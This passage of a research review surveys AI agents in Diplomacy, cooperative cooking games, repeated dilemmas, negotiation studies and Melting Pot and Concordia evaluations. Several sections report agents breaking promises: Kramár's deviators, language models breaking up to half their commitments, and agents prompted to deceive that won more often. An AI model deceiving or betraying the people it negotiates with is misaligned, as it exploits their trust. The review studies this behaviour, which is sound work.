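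An agent can still make surprising moves under such a penalty. Meta used one in Diplodocus, an agent that plays Diplomacy without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of his home centres early on. People often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus ended the game in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra worked with Meta on its later Diplomacy research, so he is not an independent judge.

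### Agreeing on joint plans

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Anthony and colleagues' agents a way to make contracts without using ordinary language. Each contract restricted two players' moves on the next turn, and at first the program enforced it.

The researchers tried two negotiation protocols. In the first, called Mutual Proposal, the only contract two players can make is peace, which bars each from entering the other's provinces or supply centres, or helping anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a higher chance of winning.

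The second protocol, Propose-Choose, allows much more exact plans. An agent can offer each of the other six players a contract that specifies every order both will give. It then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and the contract takes effect only if its partner chooses the same one. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

The agents look for contracts that both sides might choose by using the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the contract that maximises the product of the two players' gains. Suppose contract X would raise each player's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, while contract Y would raise player 1's by 2 and player 2's by 4. X has the larger product, 9 against 8. But if player 2 could gain 2 points from a deal with someone else, only its gain beyond those 2 points counts. X now scores 3 × 1 = 3 and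 Y scores 2 × 2 = 4, so Y is the better offer. The agents estimate such alternatives by simulating how all the other pairs would bargain. They can examine only a sample of the possible contracts, so they approximate the solution.

Agents that could make contracts won more often than those that could not: up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of other agents they could make contracts with.

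### Breaking promises, and punishing those who do

Kramár and colleagues then stopped enforcing the contracts. A "Simple Deviator" signs contracts but chooses its orders as if it had not. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Against agents that always kept their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Making agreements had become a weakness for the honest agents, because deviators could use each contract to predict what they would do.

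One of the two defences the researchers tried was a "Binary Negotiator", which refuses all further contracts with an agent that has broken one with it. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still come out ahead if the game had few Binary Negotiators.

A "Sanctioning Agent" goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. For the rest of the game it maximises

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ,

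where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. Suppose one set of orders would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 15%, while another would leave them with 18% and 5%. The agent picks the second, because 13 is more than 5, and gives up 2 points of its own to take 10 from the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than they did. Agents of either defensive type also kept the benefits of cooperation, because they behaved like ordinary negotiators until a partner cheated them.

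Conditional Deviators are poor strategists, though, because they break a contract for even a slight gain and so provoke punishment early. The researchers built a "Learned Deviator", which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They searched for the thresholds for these two conditions that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

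| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games it won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore removed nearly all of the gain from breaking promises. The 1.7% is relative, so if every game had one winner, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. The 99.8% figure can mislead, because the rare breaches came late, when they could decide the game. Human players often do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal.

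Punishing also hurts the punisher, so an agent may do better if it stops. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, and that continued learning could gradually reduce its cooperation. They tuned only two thresholds and kept the agents' networks fixed, so a deviator that could change its whole policy might find better ways to cheat.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

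Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, which plays the full game with people in English. It combines a planner with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that they trained further on messages from about 40,000 online games.

The planner controls the language model through "intents", which are moves for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. The planner uses the move it currently plans for Cicero and, from the moves the other player is likely to make, picks the one that would help Cicero most. If the intent is for Cicero to take Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might ask for that support and offer something in return.

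To train the model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with intents. The moves players eventually made were unreliable labels because people lie and change their minds. So the researchers trained a second model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where the players seemed honest, and used its predictions as labels. Experts later judged messages written for 126 game situations and found 93% of Cicero's consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board position.

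Each message then had to pass several filters. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that did not fit the intent. A third estimated how the other players would react and removed messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. Cicero's messages were therefore meant to be true, but it could leave hostile plans out of them.

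Cicero can still break its promises. It updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and acts on the latest version. It may promise support that it plans to give, then change its orders after another player makes a better offer.

Cicero also does not try to tell whether another player is lying. Its planner predicts what the player will do from what people usually do after such a conversation and what the player would gain by doing something else. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to end a fight with England. When England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and withdraws its own. When England asks it to leave two provinces open as well, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

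Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, and its opponents scored 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Each round of talks lasted only five minutes, which may have helped to hide its mistakes.

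Zijlstra argues that honesty in Diplomacy has strategic value because every lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again. Cicero did not learn this for itself, but its design kept it largely honest. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model their effect on its relationship with another player over the rest of the game.

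### Was it strategy or communication?

The league results do not show how much Cicero's messages helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) first tested this in 180 games that Cicero played against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the three used full English, some could send only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, which is too small a difference to distinguish from zero, while playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

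This looks very different from the large gains in the experiments by Kramár and colleagues, which came from program-enforced contracts that fixed the exact orders. A message to another copy of Cicero only changes that copy's predictions. The copies also share a planner, so they may coordinate fairly well without messages.

The researchers then ran 24 games with people, who knew that some of their opponents were bots. Cicero won 20. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance. A better comparison is between people and Cicero playing the same power. Cicero finished with more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 0.2 more as Italy to 6.9 more as Austria.

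To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's plan before the talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the player then gave an order that someone else had suggested and that was not in the original plan. A program also compared promised moves with actual ones.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
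| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. The figures for broken commitments are rougher, because only about half of the cases that the detection program flagged were real, and it could detect broken commitments to specific moves but not betrayed alliances.

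Keeping its word more often did not earn Cicero more trust. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied to it more often. By their own account, they lied in 273 messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) and 45 to other people (about 2.0%). The researchers suggest that people lied more freely to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

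Cicero's strength in these games therefore seems to have come mainly from its moves. Talk may matter more in games between people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centres that year, and the link was strongest for discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres. This is weak evidence that the tactics cause success, because good players may have more useful things to discuss.

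### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and data from human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote a program that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so that ordinary language models can play the full game. Larger models generally did better, although each model they tested played France against six copies of the same small model.

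The researchers also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another compared them with the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
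| To support a unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models broke the promises that would have most limited their freedom. But failing to act also counted as breaking a promise, and general-purpose models often give invalid support orders. Some of the apparent betrayals may therefore be mistakes, which would also explain why models kept promises to do nothing more often than other promises. These percentages cannot be compared with those for Cicero, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises.

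Good relations may also have limited a player's gains. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not send messages, but the two were almost level when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. In another test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six players that regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. All six targets were copies of Mistral-Small, so other models might respond differently.

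Researchers now use newer models and other maps. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with different personas play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies alliances in another game of conquest.

### Which lessons depend on the game?

Promises are unusually easy to police in Diplomacy. Everyone sees the orders, so a player learns within one turn whether a partner kept its word. The contracts that Kramár and colleagues used are also exact enough for a program to check. In the building contract, by contrast, firm A might never learn that firm C had held back its best crews, or might blame C for a delay that the weather caused. Sanctioning Agents that made the second mistake would punish honest partners, and the experiments do not measure how much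 cooperation this would destroy.

Other features of the game make trust harder. Players expect lies, and because only one can win outright, an alliance usually has to end. The Learned Deviator waited until its partners could no longer retaliate. Two firms that expect to trade for years may never reach that point. Kramár and colleagues expect that playing several games against the same opponents would give agents more reason to cooperate, as might a reputation system. Their agents punished only those who had cheated them personally, so a deviator could break a promise to one player without losing the trust of the rest.

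The finding most likely to hold outside Diplomacy is that an agent's honesty depends on how others respond to a broken promise. Agents that broke contracts gained a lot against agents that ignored it, and hardly anything against agents that punished it. Punishing hurts the punisher's own results, however, so each agent does better if others do it. Cicero's results show that a largely honest agent can do well among people who often lie, but its designers chose that honesty. An agent trained only to win might behave more like the Learned Deviator.

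## What changes when the partner is a human?

Agents trained only with copies of themselves can do poorly with people, as one did in Diplomacy. The same failure occurs in fully cooperative games.

### Cooking with a stranger

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) used a game based on the video game Overcooked to show that agents trained with copies of themselves can coordinate poorly with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Both earn the same points for each soup, and they can't stand on the same square. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two copies of an agent might learn to always walk clockwise. A person who walks the other way blocks the agent, which never had to learn to give way.

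Agents trained through self-play scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a simple model trained to imitate people, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents designed to play with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

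Collecting human games to learn from is slow and expensive. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained several agents separately through self-play and saved copies of each at different stages, so the collection included both beginners and experts. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them, which kept it from relying on any one partner's habits. When paired with people, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, and even higher than agents trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also strongly preferred it.

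This method prepares an agent only for the kinds of partners it trained with, and all the partners in the collection had learned to seek the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with tomatoes, in which a person who dislikes onions wants to make only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

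Later methods vary the training partners more deliberately. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the partners follow conventions chosen because they work badly with each other. Of four agents tested with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the one trained this way beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead uses a model that generates new partners and can learn from a small amount of human data. *CooT* (2025) still uses the same game, and each participant cooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

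The cooks in Overcooked share every point, so the game leaves out bargaining and betrayal. An agent can fail by misunderstanding its partner, but it can't gain at its partner's expense.

### Partners with interests of their own

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, studied people and learning agents in repeated games where their interests partly conflict. They first had 25 algorithms play each other in a wide range of two-player, two-action games. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures of success at every game length. Algorithms based on minimising regret, the central idea in champion poker programs, did poorly.

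S++ soon learned to cooperate with its copies, but when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with each other either. The researchers suspected this was because the players could not talk to each other, so they built S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to messages.

Before a game starts, S# works out a set of possible strategies, called experts, from the rules. One expert might insist on a fair arrangement and punish a partner who departs from it, while another tries to bully. S# then repeats four steps:

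- It estimates the most that each expert could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration, the average payoff it currently believes it can get.
- Among the rest, it looks for experts whose plans fit the partner's latest proposal. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.
- It chooses one expert, follows it for several rounds and sends the messages that go with its plan.
- It adjusts its aspiration according to what it earned.

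Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and S#'s aspiration level is 2.5. If the partner proposes mutual cooperation, S# drops any expert that can achieve only 1 and chooses one whose plan includes cooperating. Since its messages describe the plan it is following, S# usually does what it says it will do.

In the main study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Both kinds of pair rarely cooperated when players could not send messages. Messages from a fixed list doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both. S# made more threats and people gave more praise, but many participants could not tell S# from a human player.

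These messages were free and non-binding, like the symbols that were useless to Cao and colleagues' selfish agents. But here the players met for many rounds and could punish a partner who misled them.

Pairs of S# agents cooperated far more than pairs of people did. In a 2017 preprint of the study, the researchers attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had avoided both.

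### When people know that the partner is a machine

Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, so their results do not show how people treat a partner they know is a machine. In many experiments, people have cooperated less with machines than with other people, a difference that researchers call the machine penalty.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether language-model agents could avoid the machine penalty. In their experiment, 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before each choice. In the main version, participants knew whether their partners were people or machines. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Selfish agents cared only about their own payoff, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and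 fair agents considered both payoffs but slightly favoured their own.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. They rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with them. The cooperative agents kept their promises and almost always cooperated, but a player can safely exploit such a partner if the two will never meet again.

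Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This does not establish that a few broken promises help, because the agents that never broke a promise were mainly the cooperative ones, whose overall behavior was also different.

In the laboratory experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with *T* = 37, *R* = 30, *P* = 17 and *S* = 0. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. If a player defects once and both players defect from then on, that player gains 7 points immediately but loses 13 in every later round, compared with continued cooperation. There are four later rounds on average, so the expected later loss is 52 points.

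Participants with an AI partner knew that it was a chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2. The table shows how often both partners cooperated.

| Partner | Chat | Laboratory | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | Birmingham | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | before the first round | Lancaster | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | Lancaster | 83.2% |
| Person | before every round | Birmingham | 69.0% |

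The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round, with or without chat. When cooperation later broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Participants' rate of cooperation rose from 49% without chat to 84% with a single conversation. Talking again before every round added less than one percentage point, perhaps because the AI had done what it said it would, so there was little trust to repair.

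The estimated effects of chat and of having a human partner both come from comparing the two laboratories. Anwar and Georgalos expect the location to make no difference, since both laboratories recruit undergraduates at large British universities, and the effect of chat is probably too large for location to explain. The AI's advantage over a human partner is less certain. Human pairs had 40 seconds to talk and people with an AI had 120, although the extra time was meant to cover the chatbot's delays. Part of the 14-point gap also comes from the AI's own steady cooperation. Participants themselves cooperated only about 8 points more with the AI, and in the last three games the difference was no longer statistically clear. The results suggest that people who can talk to a machine cooperate with it at least as readily as with each other. They can't show whether people who can't talk cooperate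 less with a machine than with a human, because no human pairs played without chat.

People also seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners. The most common was tit-for-tat with a human and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at about 40%. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look the same when nobody defects. Participants kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but when the partner defected, they carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

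People exploited Wang's cooperative agents but not GPT-5.2, perhaps because they never met the cooperative agents twice, whereas GPT-5.2 could retaliate in the next round and, according to Anwar and Georgalos, punished for longer than people did.

### What should disclosure tell people?

Hiding that a partner is a machine can avoid the penalty, but it deceives people. It may also be unnecessary, since Wang and colleagues reached the same main findings when they did not tell participants what kind of partner they had.

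People may also care about who benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) compared ways of handling a machine's earnings in an online experiment with 1,198 participants. People reciprocated much more strongly when they knew a person would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. When they were told nothing about the payoff, they showed only weak concern for the machine. The researchers also found that instructions in earlier studies treated the machine's payoff in very different ways, so some of the disagreement about the machine penalty may come from what participants believed about the money.

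Wang and colleagues mention that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart. A supplier who is told only "you are talking to an AI" does not learn whose interests the agent serves or whether it can make binding offers, and might reasonably want to know both.

### How do people and language models bargain?

The Prisoner's Dilemma offers only two choices, so it can't show who gets better terms. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 bargain with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. When only the price of a property was at stake, the students took 39.7% of the available gain and GPT-5 took 60.3%. The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

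The students did better in a job negotiation with several issues, taking 53.8% of the gain, but with only 40 negotiations in the analysis, this was not significantly different from an even split. The students had received extra coaching on trading across issues, while software helped GPT-5 by tracking the talks and planning its next steps. The researchers assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate at random.

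Zhu, Cui and colleagues also measured how much joint gain two negotiators of the same kind create together. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87.4% of the highest possible total. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%. With the planning software, none of the models did significantly worse than the students. The software helped weaker models most, so part of their difficulty was probably keeping track of the issues.

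Players can earn similar totals while bargaining in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to update their estimates, played the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed for the largest gain and often rejected offers. People made concessions to be fair, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

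### One person against three language models

People were less accommodating in *Cooperate to Compete*, where Abigail O'Neill and colleagues at Berkeley studied a game similar to Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each secretly aims to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but nothing enforces the deals they make. A player can also support an opponent by placing up to two troops per turn on that opponent's territory. These troops can't go on the player's own land, so giving them away has little direct downside but strengthens a rival.

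Forty students and academics played 82 games in total, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with an AI in the human's place. The "reference agents" were a random mix of six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, also played the positions separately.

| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
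|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals closed without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People won significantly more often than the reference agents and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clearest difference in style was that people received more than five promises of support for each one they gave, while both sets of AI players gave more than they received. People also negotiated with more of their opponents and made simpler deals, which averaged 1.52 separate agreements, compared with 2.25 for the reference agents.

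Other differences are less certain. The paper gives two figures for how often people's negotiations ended in a deal: 73.5% in the introduction and a results table, and 83.5% in the main text. Both are well below the reference agents' 94.0%, so people probably did walk away more often, but the size of the difference is unclear.

People were significantly less reliable only when compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although O'Neill and colleagues also make this claim about language-model agents in general. People scored 65.4% against the reference agents' 70.2%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.43). On counteroffers, too, people differed significantly only from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the difference from the reference agents narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). That measure covers every deal a player took part in, whoever proposed it, so it partly reflects how readily the AI opponents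 accepted people's offers.

### Can agents copy what worked for people?

The researchers next changed the agents' instructions, partly to imitate the human players. They tested each change from 162 starting positions, always against other language models.

| Change to the reference agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| none | 22.2% |
| no negotiation | 12.3% |
| negotiate with one partner only | 16.7% |
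| propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% |
| seek more support | 30.9% |
| deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Agents that could not negotiate won significantly less often, which confirms that deals matter in this game. The drop for agents with one partner could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The last three changes each added 14 to 17 wins in 162 games. Each gain was significant on its own (p-values from 0.017 to 0.041), but none would clearly pass a stricter test that corrects for trying three prompts.

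The agents changed their behaviour as instructed. Those told to deceive did so in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, and kept 62.2% of their agreements, down from 70.6%. People's lower rate of keeping agreements inspired this prompt, although that difference was not significant against the reference agents.

It isn't known whether these prompts would work against people. Agents told to propose more self-serving deals still closed 95.1% of their negotiations, because their AI opponents accepted the tougher terms. People might have walked away, as even language models do in some settings. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues organised, aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal, according to Dylan Walsh's article for MIT Sloan.

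### What makes a good partner?

The agent told to deceive had the highest win rate in the last table. Win rate suits a game with one winner, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would want to deal with the agent again. In *PieArena*'s games between language models, agents tended to take a larger share when they lied more than their opponents, and a smaller share when they had a better reputation. A language model judged both lying and reputation from the transcripts. The links were weak, with a typical difference in either corresponding to about two percentage points of the gain, and they do not show what would happen if people could choose their partners based on past behaviour.

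People may also exploit an agent they trust, as they did with the cooperative agents. Honest behaviour doesn't guarantee trust either. People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected other humans, even though it broke fewer commitments. An agent that represents someone therefore has to be both trustworthy and able to refuse bad terms and respond to broken promises. S# and GPT-5.2 came closer to this, at least in simple games where every defection was visible.

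An agent should also serve the person it represents, but people may not use it in the way that brings the most gain. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different, private values for the colours. One might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would decide whether to accept. Every participant played three games, each with a different form of optional help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted for the player.

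More participants chose the adviser as their favourite (44%) than the delegate (19%), but the groups' total gain rose significantly only when players could use the delegate. In all three games, the AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own, but people using the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored these proposals and went back to the trades they would have made anyway.

Delegates also raised the gains of players without one by 21.6%, because the delegates made better offers. The evidence that they helped their own users was only suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that they helped the group, so a user who wants the best price might have good reason to keep control.

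The researchers also told every player exactly what each chip was worth, so the delegate could easily find out what its user wanted. A person selling a house may care about who will live there, or may not know the lowest price they would accept until an offer arrives. If such a seller overrides the AI, they could be correcting its mistake about what they want, even if the override loses them money.

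Serving its user can also make an agent a worse partner to everyone else. An online study described in The Psychologist found that people with worse past experiences of negotiating were more willing to use deceptive tactics. A faithful agent will bluff if such a person tells it to, and the person on the other side will then have reason to trust it less.

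## Do the skills carry over to strangers and new situations?

An agent that acts for a company will meet many strangers, including people and agents that other developers have trained. Its score with its own training partners is weak evidence of how well it will do with them. For example, in the Stag Hunt with the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation brings each player 4 and mutual defection brings each 1. Suppose one agent always cooperates and another plays tit-for-tat. Both earn 4 a round in training with copies of themselves. Over ten rounds with a stranger that always defects, the agent that always cooperates earns nothing, while the tit-for-tat agent earns 9 because it defects after the first round.

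Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who don't test agents with strangers can mistake the agents' growing familiarity with each other for progress.

### Testing agents in the majority and as visitors

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* with more than 80 test scenarios, and the 2022 version has over 250. Each scenario combines a substrate (the physical setting and its rules) with a background population of co-players that the researchers prepared in advance. Developers can train their own agents, called the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background population only in the test, where they get no further training. Since the agents already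 know the setting, a poor result is probably due to the unfamiliar co-players.

In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, for example, some background players clean only if others do. A focal agent that has learned to leave the cleaning to its training partners may end up in a group where nobody cleans.

Leibo and colleagues explain the kinds of test using the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

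- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. This usually tests whether their way of cooperating survives the arrival of a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, background players are the majority. A common use is to see whether a newcomer can notice the local conventions and follow them.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

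The main score is the average reward of the focal agents, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is often an "exploiter", an agent that the researchers trained directly on the test scenario.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version in which the agents shared their rewards. In the games based on the Stag Hunt and on Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Since neither kind of reward works in every game, an agent needs some way to tell when it can cooperate without being exploited.

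In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in training and in most tests, but badly in the universalization tests, where copies of one agent filled every place. Some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

### High scores without cooperation

Unfamiliar co-players don't guarantee that a high score reflects social skill. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams' entries faced 51 hidden scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, the researchers estimated a general success rate ρ and a separate rate θⱼ for each of seven skills. The expected score in a scenario is

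Λ = Πⱼ [(1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ],

where δⱼ is 1 if the scenario needs skill *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an entry's ρ is 0.95 and its rate for reciprocity is 0.5. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario that needs none of the seven skills, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37, in one that needs only reciprocity.

The highest-scoring entries had higher values of ρ, so they did especially well in scenarios that called for none of these skills. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each substrate. Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation made little difference. They also warn that some skill estimates are uncertain because few scenarios called for those skills.

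### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the same method to language-model agents in a contest held in 2024. In Concordia, a text-based simulator, agents write what they want to say or do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. The contest had five settings:

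- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, although each can earn more by working while the others strike.
- Friends with different favourite pubs choose where to meet, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

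The 25 teams practised on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the teams' agents on 14 hidden ones, which changed the time, the place and the players. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could design only the program around the model, including its memory, calculations and prompts.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and most did about as well or worse. Scores varied widely by scenario, and the average approached 0.9 in one of them.

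Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers chose these labels before the contest, so they couldn't have fitted them to the results. But the labels overlap heavily with the settings. "Convention following" applies only to the reality show, and "coordination" only to the pubs. A low score on either label may mean that agents lack the skill, or that something else about the setting was hard.

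Smith and colleagues report other limits. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios. The model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and teams often found that an agent's words did not match its later actions. All the scenarios were text only.

The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence about models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Gemma 2. The contest is better evidence about agent design, because all the teams used the same model. The winning agent looked for common ground among the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit. Two teams built agents that tried to recognise and cooperate with their own copies, which can help in resident mode but is of little use to a lone visitor. Those two agents came 20th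 and 23rd of 26 in the first round, counting the baseline.

### Rankings depend on who else is playing

In the final round, the top five agents and the baseline played against each other. The organisers ranked them by Elo, a rating system used in chess, and by three voting rules that treat each comparison between two agents as a vote.

| Agent | First round, Elo (of 26) | Final round, Elo (of 6) | Final round, voting rules |
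|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal (winner) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 | 6 |

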